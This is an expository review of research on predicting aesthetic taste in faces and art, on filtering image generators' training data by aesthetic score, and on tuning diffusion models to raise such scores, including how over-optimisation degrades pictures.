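So the case of equal variances is quite realistic for faces. In the first experiment, even a perfect average would have a correlation of only about 0.63 with a single rating, noise included. Medical News Today describes a similar result from a much larger project, an online test run by Laura Germine and Jeremy Wilmer with over 35,000 participants. They estimated that a person agrees with others about half the time on which faces are attractive, though this describes a statistical result loosely.

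Most of the remaining variance in Hönekopp's experiments came from some judges giving higher ratings overall. These judges might have found people more attractive in general, or they might only have used the scale differently. In the third experiment, judges who gave higher ratings tended to look at the faces for longer, which suggests their ratings partly reflected greater attraction. Counting all of this variance as private taste would raise the private shares to 0.57, 0.65 and 0.57. It would not change the limit on r, because adding a point to all of a judge's ratings leaves their order and spacing the same.

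The split also depends heavily on which faces people see. When Hönekopp kept only the faces with middling average ratings, the private share rose to 0.84, which limits r to 0.40. With only the most and least attractive faces, the share fell to 0.35, which limits r to 0.81. Private taste had about the same variance in both sets, but the average ratings varied much less among the middling faces. An average score therefore works well for separating very attractive pictures from very unattractive ones, but is much less useful to someone choosing among several pictures of similar quality.

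### Landscapes, buildings and paintings

People agree less about art than about faces. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared judgements of faces, natural landscapes, architecture and paintings. Agreement was high for faces and landscapes, and lower for paintings and buildings. When people judged the same pictures again, they were about equally consistent in all four domains, so more careless answers can't explain the lower agreement about paintings.

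*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* applied Hönekopp's method to 95 women's ratings of 100 faces and 100 abstract artworks. Private taste had a much larger share for the artworks than for the faces. A larger private share lowers the limit on r, so a perfect average would predict one person's taste in abstract art less well than their taste in faces.

One possible explanation is that faces and landscapes matter to nearly everyone in similar ways. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) notes that people tend to like open views and water, and suggests that art and architecture have no such clear relevance for most people. Upbringing may also play a part. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, a twin study, found that only environment, including the environment twins share, seemed to affect how typical a person's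 taste in abstract images was.

Even so, how much people like a painting is partly predictable from the painting itself. Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art* reports on a 2021 study by Iigaya and colleagues, who predicted ratings from low-level visual features and higher-level ones that require more interpretation. The same features also predicted the ratings of people whose answers had not been used to fit the model. The researchers found that a neural network trained only to recognise objects had developed features that predicted liking, which may help explain why simple predictors built on CLIP work.

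John O'Doherty, one of the researchers, said that they had not managed to explain the preferences unique to an individual. He suggested that these might depend on what a painting means to the viewer or on their past experiences. If so, a model would need information about the viewer as well as the picture to predict these preferences.

### Do people from different cultures agree?

Hönekopp's second experiment gives some idea of how much group differences matter, because it included judges of three races. Judges gave faces of their own race an average rating of 3.5 and faces of other races 3.3. That gap is small compared with the effect of private taste, which typically moved a rating by about 0.8 points. None of the Asian or Black judges were born in Germany, but they had lived there for two years on average and might have picked up some local standards.

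Two datasets can be compared on the artworks they share. *LAPIS* (Maerten, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains ratings of 11,723 artworks in 26 styles. About 550 people rated them from 0 to 100, and the dataset identifies who gave each rating. *XPASS-Vis* (2026) reused 2,345 of these artworks and added fashion photographs and landscapes. Its raters were 129 university students in Japan and China.

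Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, trained a model on the LAPIS ratings to give each artwork a single score, regardless of who was rating it, and tested it on the students. The correlation between its scores and an individual student's ratings of the artworks averaged 0.466. A model trained on the students' own ratings did only slightly better, at 0.473. The two groups' average tastes therefore seem fairly similar, though LAPIS had over four times as many raters, which could have helped its model.

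The groups differed more in how much their members disagreed. The LAPIS raters disagreed with one another much more than the students did, even when Higashi reduced LAPIS to the same number of people and ratings. Culture is only one possible reason. The groups also used different rating scales, and they may have differed in age and in how they were recruited.

### Can a model learn one person's taste?

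A personalised predictor estimates the rating a particular person would give. Higashi's version represents each picture by eight numbers and each person by four. It estimates the four numbers from a small sample of that person's ratings. The simplest personal model lets people differ in how much weight they give to each quality of a picture, but not in which end of the scale they prefer. A more flexible model also lets one person prefer abstract pictures and another prefer figurative ones.

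Higashi tested the models on people whose ratings were not used in training. The figures below are correlations with ratings that the model had not used to learn the person's taste. The personal predictions come from the flexible model, except for faces, where allowing reversals made no clear difference.

| Pictures and raters | Ratings used per person | Other people's average | Personal prediction |
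|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2,501 raters | 20 | 0.590 | 0.622 |
| Artworks, 551 LAPIS raters | 100 | 0.436 | 0.575 |
| Artworks, 129 students | 100 | 0.478 | 0.508 |
| Fashion photographs, 129 students | 100 | 0.430 | 0.362 |
| Landscapes, 129 students | 100 | 0.483 | 0.464 |

In LAPIS, other people's average accounts for about 19 percent of the variation in a person's ratings, and the personal prediction for about 33 percent. Some of the rest is noise that no model could predict. With 20 ratings per person, Higashi got about 70 percent of the improvement over a model that gave everyone the same score that it got with 100. The personal model also worked about as well on artworks that nobody had rated during training, which matters for image generators because most of their pictures are new.

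The benefit was much smaller for other pictures. On two sets of ordinary photographs, the gain over a common score was below 0.04 with 100 ratings per person, and the simpler personal model gave no reliable gain with 20 ratings per person. For the students' fashion and landscape pictures, the personal prediction was worse than the average of other people's ratings. The numbers used to represent those pictures seem to have left out too much of what mattered, and learning about the individual improved the model's predictions too little to make up for this.

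Personalisation worked best on LAPIS because some of its raters had opposite preferences. They differed most in whether they preferred abstract or figurative art. Most leaned towards figurative works, but 28 percent leaned towards abstract ones. An image generator tuned to the average preference would move towards figurative art, away from what that 28 percent like. Preferences were spread continuously with a single peak, so these raters did not form a separate group. For faces, Higashi found no clear sign of such reversals. People seemed to want the same qualities but to care about them to different degrees.

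People who disagreed with the majority about art were no more likely than others to disagree with it about fashion or landscapes. An app therefore can't use someone's unconventional taste in paintings to predict equally unconventional taste in clothes.

Better models might get more out of the same ratings. Maerten and colleagues tested two existing personalised predictors on LAPIS and found that both made similar mistakes, so the difficulty probably wasn't specific to one design. Other researchers have changed what they ask people. *Learning Personalized Photographic Style from Pairwise User Preferences* (2026) uses choices between two versions of a photograph. Its dataset contains about 60,000 choices from 767 people, who each made roughly 78 in a session of about 10 to 20 minutes. A session like that is reasonable for a photographer setting up an editing program, but probably too much for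 someone who wants a single picture.

Interviews might reduce the number of ratings needed, because a person can say that she dislikes crowds or grew up by the sea. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (2026), a language model interviewed people about their taste, and the researchers report that its predictions were more accurate than those of human predictors. But the study had only 30 participants, all in their twenties and 25 of them men, which is too small and uniform a group to show that the method would work for people in general.

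### Predicting taste from age or gender

It would be easier to predict a person's taste from facts such as age, gender and education, without collecting their ratings first. There is some evidence that such facts help. Chen, Strafforello and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches*, found that education and experience with art or photography were important factors in why people's ratings differed. Removing some of the personal information from the models in *LAPIS* made their predictions worse.

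But groups can differ on average even when group membership is a poor guide to an individual's taste. In Higashi's analysis of LAPIS, the four numbers inferred from a person's ratings accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation in preference for abstract art, but contained almost no information about the person's age, sex or stated interest in art. Two women of the same age can have opposite tastes in painting, and a model given only their age and gender has to make the same prediction for both.

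Language models can also match one group's responses more closely than another's. In *AesBiasBench*, Li, Po and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models that accept images, mainly on photographs that 438 people had rated. The models judged each photograph with and without a description of the viewer. One task was to choose the emotion the picture would evoke, such as awe, fear or amusement. Without a description, 17 of the 19 models gave answers closer to women's than to men's, but when the prompts specified gender, 17 were closer to men's.

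For 13 of the 15 models with detailed results, specifying gender made the answers less similar to women's own answers. Similarity fell by 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.38 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Adding gender to the prompt to make predictions more personal would therefore have served women worse on this task. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the test shows why developers should compare a simulated viewer with real ones before relying on it.

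### Would personal scores only reinforce existing taste?

A personal score could trap people in the taste they already have. Suppose an app learns from 100 ratings that Anna prefers figurative paintings. It shows her more of them, and her new ratings reinforce its prediction. She hardly ever sees an abstract painting, so she doesn't discover that she would have come to love Rothko, and the app gets few ratings that could correct its prediction. *Human-Centered Evaluation of Aesthetic Quality Assessment Models Using a Smartphone Camera Application* (Goree, Domingo and Crandall, 2025) points to research showing that people's taste changes at every stage of life. A model fitted to last year's ratings would keep choosing paintings for the taste Anna had then, and might slow the change in her taste by limiting what she sees.

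One reply is that a common score has a similar effect, pushing people towards a taste that may not be theirs. *Correct for Whom?* (Goree, Khoo and Crandall, 2023) estimates that up to 30 percent of the rankings in a standard test may conflict with a given user's taste. This is close to the 25 percent expected if shared and private taste had equal variance.

A better reply is that an app can predict what Anna likes without showing her only that. It could choose one picture in five from those whose appeal to her is uncertain, or let her reset what it has learned. Goree and colleagues recommend letting users adjust such models or reject them altogether.

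Their own experiment suggests that people differ in how much of this control they want. They gave 12 students a camera app without a shutter button. The app took a photo every second and kept it if one of four general-purpose scoring models rated it well above the previous ten. One student complained that "this model used me, not I used the model", and another said he didn't care what an AI found beautiful. But two others were inclined to trust a model's scores over their own taste. People who defer to a score may not use the controls meant to protect them.

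The students' favourite model, named by seven of them, classified 70.8 percent of test photographs correctly. Six named a more accurate model, which classified 74.0 percent correctly (some named both). With so few students, that is practically a tie, but they found the preferred model consistent and understandable. This matters for the objection because if Anna can tell what an app selects for, she can more easily notice that it has stopped showing her abstract paintings and correct it.

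It is still unclear whether personal scores narrow people's taste. The students used the camera app for about an hour at most, and Higashi analysed existing ratings. To find out, researchers would have to give some people personalised recommendations and others a more varied selection, then compare how their tastes had changed after several months.

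## How are scores used to choose training images?

People who build image generators run a scoring model over billions of web images, set a threshold and keep the images that reach it. The generator isn't trained on the rest, so it can't learn from them what a harbour or a birthday cake might look like.

Choosing a cut-off is harder than scoring the images, because the scale has no natural point at which a picture becomes good enough, and developers often decide by eye. LAION looked at samples scored by its first predictor and concluded that images scoring below 5 were of limited use for training generators. For *4KLSDB* (2026), a dataset of very large photographs, researchers scored about 390,000 images with a model called Q-Align, looked at what several cut-offs would keep, and chose to keep the top 80 percent.

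Schuhmann used LAION's second predictor to sort 2.37 billion web images with English captions into overlapping subsets:

| Minimum score | Images kept | Share of the collection |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Raising the threshold from 4.5 to 5 halves the collection, but raising it from 5 to 6 removes 98 percent of what is left. A threshold is also hard to interpret without knowing which model produced the scores. About 326 million images with English captions (15 percent of them) scored 6 or more with LAION's first predictor, but only 12 million did with its second.

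### Which versions of Stable Diffusion used a threshold?

Stable Diffusion's developers released version 1 as a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion*, the model card for the series, lists the training data for each checkpoint. The developers set no minimum aesthetic score for the images used to train the first checkpoint, v1-1. They trained it for 237,000 steps on LAION's images with English captions, then for 194,000 steps on 170 million high-resolution images.

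The threshold was first used in v1-2, which continued training from v1-1 for 515,000 steps. Its images had to score above 5, be at least 512 pixels in both width and height, and have an estimated watermark probability below one half. Both v1-3 and v1-4 continued from v1-2 with the same aesthetic threshold. The card has two entries for v1-4, with different step counts. Training therefore began with a broad range of images, but over 60 percent of the training steps leading to v1-4 used only images that scored above 5.

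For version 2, the developers started from scratch and applied a lower threshold from the first step. Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base* lists a threshold of 4.5, which would keep about half of LAION's English-captioned images instead of a quarter. Later versions are harder to trace. Taylor and colleagues note that the card for Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024, mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". They also report that researchers widely use the 6.5+ subset to fine-tune generators and test new training methods.

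### Two thousand hand-picked photographs

Meta selected images much more strictly in *Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023), training a generator on 1.1 billion images and then fine-tuning it on just 2,000. Automatic filters, including an aesthetic score, first cut a pool of billions of images to a few hundred million. More filters, some based on signals such as the number of likes, reduced it to 200,000. General annotators then kept 20,000 of these, and photography specialists chose the final 2,000.

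The aesthetic score was used to remove weak pictures, while specialists chose the best ones. This was sensible because a commonly used score ranks pictures of similar quality poorly. The specialists followed detailed guidelines, looking for vibrant colours, strong contrast and a sense of depth, and avoiding monochrome images. They also had to consider whether each picture was among the best photos they had ever seen of its subject. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that such criteria are subjective and depend on culture.

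Annotators compared pictures from the generator before and after fine-tuning. They preferred the fine-tuned version's looks 82.9 percent of the time on one set of prompts, against 15.4 percent for the original, and the rest were ties. On a second set, the figures were 91.2 and 7.9 percent. Dai and colleagues also varied the number of fine-tuning pictures and compared the results with SDXL, a leading public generator at the time:

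| Fine-tuning pictures | Preferred to SDXL |
|---|---|
| None | 24.8% |
| 100 | 60.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 2,000 | 67.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 100 pictures. A hundred photographs can hardly teach a generator what things look like, so these results support Dai and colleagues' explanation that it could already make attractive pictures and only needed steering towards them. But the experiment varied the number of pictures, not their quality. The fine-tuning pictures also had captions written by hand, and the researchers increased a setting that helps the generator produce high contrast. There was no comparison group of ordinary photographs treated in the same way, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from choosing beautiful ones.

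### Who still filters by aesthetic score?

Many developers still filter training images by aesthetic score, often only in the later stages of training. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven stages of filtering for Alibaba's image generator. The early stages remove damaged files, duplicates, blurry pictures and images that don't match their captions. The aesthetic filter comes in at the fifth stage, when training moves from images of about 256 pixels to 640. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes a purpose-built aesthetic predictor whose threshold changed as training progressed, so that the early stages kept a wide range of subjects and the later ones put more weight on visual appeal.

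Developers often keep the details private. The Qwen-Image team says its aesthetic filter removes images with "poor composition or visual appeal", but names neither the scorer nor the threshold. For *Z-Image* (2025), developers trained a scorer on labels from professional annotators. For *WeLM-Image* (2026), developers built a scorer from pairwise comparisons made by people or models, reflecting what they call their "internal criteria". They used it as part of a process that reduced about 5 billion images to 600 million. For *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), developers used an aesthetic model to remove unattractive images while trying to keep a mix of realistic, artistic and design-oriented styles. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) lists Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 among the systems whose developers put web images through successive quality filters, though such filters do not necessarily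 include an aesthetic score.

Outsiders can audit the LAION predictor because anyone can download it and run it on pictures of their choice. They cannot test a private scorer this way, and a general description such as "professional annotators" doesn't show which pictures those annotators liked.

Some developers publish the cutoffs they use. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) removed every image that scored below 60 on ArtiMuse, an aesthetic model from 2025. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) used the language model Qwen3-VL to score each image's aesthetics from 0 to 100. Qwen3-VL assigns a probability to each of four bands, such as 51–75, and the score is the average of the bands weighted by those probabilities. The developers say this avoids the model's bias towards particular digits. They first discarded images that lacked required text or fitted their prompts poorly, then kept only images in the top 70 percent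 for aesthetics, which meant a score of at least about 74. About 45 percent of the photographs in two large collections passed all three rules, and the aesthetic rule removed the fewest.

People may still judge the final fine-tuning pictures, as they did at Meta. In *JoyAI-Image* (2026), annotators gave candidates marks of 5, 4, 3 or 0 for aesthetics, information density and purity of style, weighted at 50, 30 and 20 percent. The developers wanted pictures that a generator could learn a lot from, which aren't always the most beautiful ones. For example, a photograph of a single boat in fog that gets 5 for aesthetics, 3 for density and 5 for style has a total of 2.5 + 0.9 + 1 = 4.4. A crowded market scene with marks of 4, 5 and 5 gets 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5, so it ranks higher even though the annotators found it less attractive.

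### How a small gap in scores becomes a large one

A high threshold can greatly change the mix of pictures even if average scores differ only slightly between subjects. Suppose paintings of mountains score 5.4 on average and paintings of markets score 5.0, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6. That shape is a reasonable assumption for the middle of the scale. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) found that the aesthetic scores of 39 million web images roughly followed a bell curve centred near 5.

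To reach 6.5, a market painting has to be

(6.5 − 5.0) / 0.6 = 2.5

standard deviations above its group's average. A mountain painting needs only (6.5 − 5.4) / 0.6 = 1.83. On a bell curve, 0.6 percent of cases lie beyond the first point and 3.3 percent beyond the second. At lower thresholds the difference is smaller:

| Threshold | Markets that pass | Mountains that pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
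| 4.5 | 79.8% | 93.3% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 50.0% | 74.8% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4.8% | 15.9% | 3.3 |
| 6.5 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 5.4 |

If the collection started with a million pictures of mountains and a million of markets, a cutoff score of 6.5 would leave a set that was 84 percent mountains. A generator fine-tuned on that set would be trained on about five mountains for every market, although the scores for the two subjects were less than half a point apart.

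LAION's figures suggest that the effect could be even stronger in practice. Three million images scored at least 6.25, but only 625,000 scored at least 6.5. If a style's scores were distributed like those of the whole collection and the predictor added 0.25 points to each of its pictures, nearly five times as many of them would reach 6.5.

Differences in spread matter too. If both groups averaged 5.0 but the mountains had a standard deviation of 0.7, then 1.6 percent of the mountains would pass a threshold of 6.5, against 0.6 percent of the markets. Predictors tend to give unusual art middling scores, so a high threshold can remove an unfamiliar style even if its average score is no lower than that of other styles.

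The filter exaggerates the gap whether people really do like the mountains slightly more or the gap is an error that comes from the scorer's training data. Taylor and colleagues audited the 6.5+ subset and found that some groups of people and kinds of art were much more likely to be included than others.

### Who does a learned filter remove?

The most detailed evidence on this is about a different filter, which uses CLIP to score how well an image matches its caption. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited this filter on DataComp, a public benchmark for building image datasets. They applied it to 12.8 million image-caption pairs, kept the best-matching 30 percent and compared the pass rates of different groups.

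Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed the CLIP filter less often than captions with other identity terms. English captions passed 48 percent of the time, so their share of the data rose from 36 percent to about 57 percent. This is expected because CLIP learned from English captions, and it shows how a filter can reproduce the make-up of its training data. Stock-photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website.

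Hong and colleagues also looked at about 11,000 images in which Amazon's face-recognition software found exactly one face. The software labelled 42 percent more images as male than as female before filtering, and 64 percent more after. They call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because a group that was already smaller lost a larger share of its images. The pattern was less clear for race. When they grouped the faces by their CLIP embeddings, white faces, the largest group, had the second-lowest pass rate, and Black faces had the highest.

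Software guessed the groups, and it makes mistakes about gender and race. The differences may not come from how CLIP treats the people shown. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions, and Hong and colleagues say they have not shown causation. But whatever the cause, the same images are missing from a generator's training data. The effect on gender was modest partly because the filter kept nearly a third of the data. If LAION's aesthetic scores had a similar gap, a threshold of 6.5, which keeps one image in four thousand, would probably change the mixture much more.

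### Does filtering make generators better?

There is good reason to filter training images, because unfiltered web data contains broken files, logos, banners, blurred snapshots and watermarked product shots. The Qwen-Image team uses separate filters for many such problems, including QR codes and barcodes. If many of a generator's training pictures have watermarks, some of the pictures it produces will too. Useless pictures also take up computing time. Z-Image's developers estimate that training their model cost about $628,000, which they consider low, and credit part of the saving to careful data selection.

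Most of this supports filters for specific defects, though, and an aesthetic score is a poor substitute for them. An aesthetic filter might keep a lovely photograph with a watermark and reject a sharp, accurately captioned picture of a drainpipe, which is the kind of picture a generator needs to learn to draw drainpipes. Using the filter late in training is a reasonable compromise, because the generator has already been trained on many such pictures by then.

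The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) recommends describing defects instead of removing the pictures that have them. The team removed duplicates and AI-generated images but kept the rest, about 3 billion pictures, though the original sources may already have filtered out some. If a picture had a watermark or a blurry face, the team mentioned this in its caption. In principle, the generator then learns to associate watermarks with the word "watermark" and is less likely to add one when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

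They based this choice partly on an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system to measure what it contributes. They trained two copies of a small generator, one on about 1.2 billion images and the other on the 43 percent that passed an extra filter. The filter had limits on size, shape, brightness, colour saturation, watermarks and entropy, as well as a minimum "natural score". Higher results are better on all of these tests:

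| Test | Without the extra filter | With the extra filter |
|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench | 82.42 | 82.41 |
| GenEval | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| OneIG | 0.436 | 0.348 |
| Text-rendering part of OneIG | 0.524 | 0.118 |

The filter mainly damaged the generator's ability to write legible text. OneIG is the average of five parts, so the fall in text rendering accounts for about nine-tenths of the overall fall. The entropy rule, which required a value of at least 4, may be one reason. If the developers measured the entropy of pixel colours in bits, a page of black letters on white would have a value below 1, so a rule meant to remove blank images would also have removed many pages of text.

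This was a single run of each version, on small images, and the filter did not include an aesthetic score. The tests also mostly measure whether a picture follows its prompt, not whether people find it attractive. Comparing the Stable Diffusion checkpoints doesn't isolate the effect of filtering either, because the filtered versions also trained for longer than the unfiltered one. A better experiment would train two generators for the same number of steps, one on images above an aesthetic threshold and the other on a random sample of the same size. People could then judge how attractive the pictures are, including pictures of things the filter tends to remove.

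## What happens when an image model is tuned to raise a score?

Filtering training images changes what a generator learns from. Developers can also fine-tune a trained generator so that its pictures score higher. The score serves as the reward, so errors in the score affect the pictures the generator makes.

### The objective

A developer who cared only about high scores could end up with a generator that makes nearly the same picture for every prompt. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give it for language models, and it has the same form for images:

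maximise E[r(x, c)] − β × KL(p ‖ p₀).

Here r(x, c) is the score of picture x for prompt c, and E is the average over the pictures that the tuned generator makes. The tuned generator makes a given picture with probability p, and the original generator makes it with probability p₀. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/p₀) over the tuned generator's pictures. It is 0 if tuning has changed nothing, and it grows as the tuned generator makes more pictures that the original would rarely have made. β sets the weight of this penalty.

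The generator that maximises this objective makes each picture with a probability proportional to

p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β).

Suppose 10 percent of a generator's seascapes show a sunset, and sunsets score exactly 1 point more than other seascapes. With β = 1, the best share of sunsets is 23 percent. It rises to 45 percent with β = 0.5 and to nearly 100 percent with β = 0.1. These shares are the same whether sunsets score higher because people like them or because the scorer overrates them.

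### How developers raise the score

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a high reward. Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization (DDPO), from 2023, treats each step of noise removal as a decision. The generator makes a batch of pictures, the scorer rates them, and training makes the steps that led to above-average pictures more likely. DDPO needs only the final score, so it works even with a reward such as the picture's compressed file size. But the score arrives after dozens of steps, and DDPO gives each step the same credit.

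Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 usually add no randomness after the starting noise, which leaves no chance variations between steps to reinforce. Flow-GRPO, from 2025, puts some randomness back. It also compares several pictures made for the same prompt, using

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

The four ocean pictures that scored 0.58, 0.27, −1.41 and −2.03 would get advantages of 1.12, 0.83, −0.69 and −1.26. Training would make the steps that produced the first two more likely and those that produced the last two less likely. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that DDPO failed to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 on two of five rewards, while training with group comparisons stayed stable on all five.

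Back-propagation uses more information from the scorer. A learned scorer is a network, so a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the score. It can then continue the calculation backwards through the generator to find how to change the generator's weights. DRaFT and AlignProp, both from 2023, work this way. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods produced visible changes in FLUX within 30 training steps, while group comparisons took over 100.

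The calculation takes a lot of computing power, however, and DRaFT becomes unstable when it covers more than about five steps of noise removal. ReFL, from the ImageReward paper, stops partway through the noise removal, predicts the finished picture in a single jump and scores that prediction. The prediction is accurate only late in the process. Both methods therefore train mainly the last steps, which determine texture and colour rather than composition.

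A developer can also train on preferred pairs without a separate scorer. The formula for the best generator can be turned around to express the score through the probabilities, as β × log(p/p₀) plus a constant. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that people prefer picture w to picture l:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β[log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))]).

Training adjusts the generator to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which raises the chance of the preferred picture relative to the other one. Diffusion models do not give these probabilities directly, so the Diffusion-DPO method estimates them from how well the tuned and original generators remove noise from each picture. The pairs can come from people or from a scorer's rankings. If they come from a scorer, the generator learns the scorer's errors.

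The simplest version of search, called best-of-n, generates n pictures and keeps the one with the highest score. Another version uses back-propagation to adjust the starting noise so that it leads to a higher score. Liang and colleagues trained a network, called a critic, to estimate the final score from a half-finished picture, and used it to steer the remaining steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one steered picture scored higher than the best of several unsteered ones. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it scored lower than the best of several but still higher than a single unsteered picture.

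### Why the best-scoring picture is overrated

Suppose a picture's score is its quality plus an error. The two are independent, and both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. On average, the largest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 pictures scores about

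2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5.

Quality and error vary by the same amount, so on average they contribute equally to a high score. The winning picture has a quality of only about 1.8, and the rest of its score is error. Someone who could see quality directly would have picked a picture with a quality of 2.5.

| Pictures to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
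| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Under these assumptions, the score exaggerates the improvement by a factor of two, but searching harder still gives better pictures.

That changes if the scorer occasionally makes very large errors. Suppose one picture in 100 has a glow that adds 8 points to its score without improving its quality. Among 100 pictures, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one has the glow, and a picture that has it will almost certainly be chosen. The chosen picture's average score rises to about 6.6, but its average quality falls to about 0.8. Choosing from 10 pictures would give a lower average score (2.7) but higher average quality (1.0). This is over-optimisation in the strict sense, because searching through more pictures lowers the average quality of the one chosen.

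A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. When both quality and error follow bell curves, a picture that scores 10 most likely has a quality of 5 and an error of 5, and only about one picture in 1.3 trillion scores that high. If one picture in a billion had an error of 10 for some other reason, such pictures would outnumber the rest at that score by several hundred to one. Their quality would be barely above average, since the error alone was enough to reach the score.

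Random sampling would hardly ever find a one-in-a-billion picture, but back-propagation can, because it calculates which changes raise the score and keeps making them. Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in training, where higher scores at first go with real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the generator towards outputs that are rare in the scorer's training data, where the score is least reliable. The LAION predictor is especially vulnerable because its formula is linear, so more of a rewarded feature always raises the score, even when the picture already has too much of it.

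### What happens to the pictures

Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, optimised the starting noise of FLUX to raise LAION's aesthetic score. They used prompts for pictures of animals, ran 500 steps for each picture and checked the results every 100 steps with two scores that the optimisation did not use, HPSv2 and ImageReward. When nothing constrained the noise, the aesthetic score rose while the other two steadily fell and the pictures developed cartoon-like flaws, a pattern researchers call reward hacking.

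Other exploits show up in the subject matter. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a preference model trained on about 800,000 comparisons from HPSv3's dataset and used to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a fast version of Flow-GRPO. Each training step used 18 pictures for each of 32 prompts. PickScore, the held-out measure, rose with the reward at first, then stalled or fell.

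By step 780, after about 450,000 pictures, the generator sometimes added people who were not in the prompt. It also drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt did not specify a realistic style. Liu and colleagues noticed that their preference model tended to score pictures with people higher, which would explain the added people. They show examples but do not report how often either change occurred. Both changes could also make a generator's pictures more alike, and higher scores for pictures with people matter more if the scorer also gives higher scores to attractive faces.

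Among existing scorers, HPSv2 tends to favour reddish pictures, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones, according to Shen and colleagues. Earlier researchers found that popular scorers also favoured smooth images with little detail. A small bias may hardly matter when someone sorts finished photographs, but tuning can make it visible in everything the generator makes.

Two tuning methods can reach the same score but do different amounts of damage. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this by tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods until its aesthetic score was close to 6.0, then comparing the results on 12 other automatic measures. The table shows four of those measures. NIQE measures how far a picture departs from the statistics of natural photographs, so lower is better. SGPO is the researchers' own method.

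| Method | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 5.51 | 21.29 | 0.916 | 0.280 | 4.13 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 20.99 | 0.897 | 0.266 | 6.97 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 21.12 | 0.793 | 0.271 | 4.80 |
| D3PO | 5.97 | 21.10 | 0.829 | 0.276 | 5.00 |
| B2Diff | 6.03 | 21.09 | 0.965 | 0.279 | 5.65 |
| DenseReward | 6.01 | 21.41 | 0.723 | 0.273 | 5.03 |
| TDPO | 6.07 | 21.31 | 0.676 | 0.261 | 6.05 |
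| SGPO | 5.97 | 21.56 | 0.998 | 0.278 | 4.27 |

All seven methods raised the aesthetic score by about half a point. All seven also lowered HPSv2 and worsened NIQE, though SGPO did so only slightly. ImageReward fell for five methods and rose for two. The aesthetic score alone is therefore a poor measure of what tuning has done to a generator.

The held-out scores can also move in opposite directions. DenseReward raised PickScore but lowered ImageReward from 0.916 to 0.723. A researcher who checked only one of these scores would have judged DenseReward harmless or harmful depending on which one it was.

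### What people thought of the pictures

Most of these studies measure the damage with other learned scores. This is easy, but those scores may share the errors of the one used as the reward. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all build on similar networks and were trained on pictures from earlier generators. If all three overrate smooth skin, tuning an image model to raise one score will tend to raise the other two.

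Shen and colleagues also collected human ratings. They used a version of HPSv2 as the reward to tune FLUX with several methods, including DanceGRPO, which is a group-comparison method, and their own method, SRPO. They then made pictures for 500 prompts. Five of ten trained annotators judged the pictures for each prompt, rating several qualities as excellent, good, pass or fail. Three experts helped train the annotators and resolve disagreements.

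| | HPSv2.1 (the reward) | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | Excellent realism | Excellent aesthetics | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.289 | 5.87 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.90 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT variant | 0.296 | 5.73 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
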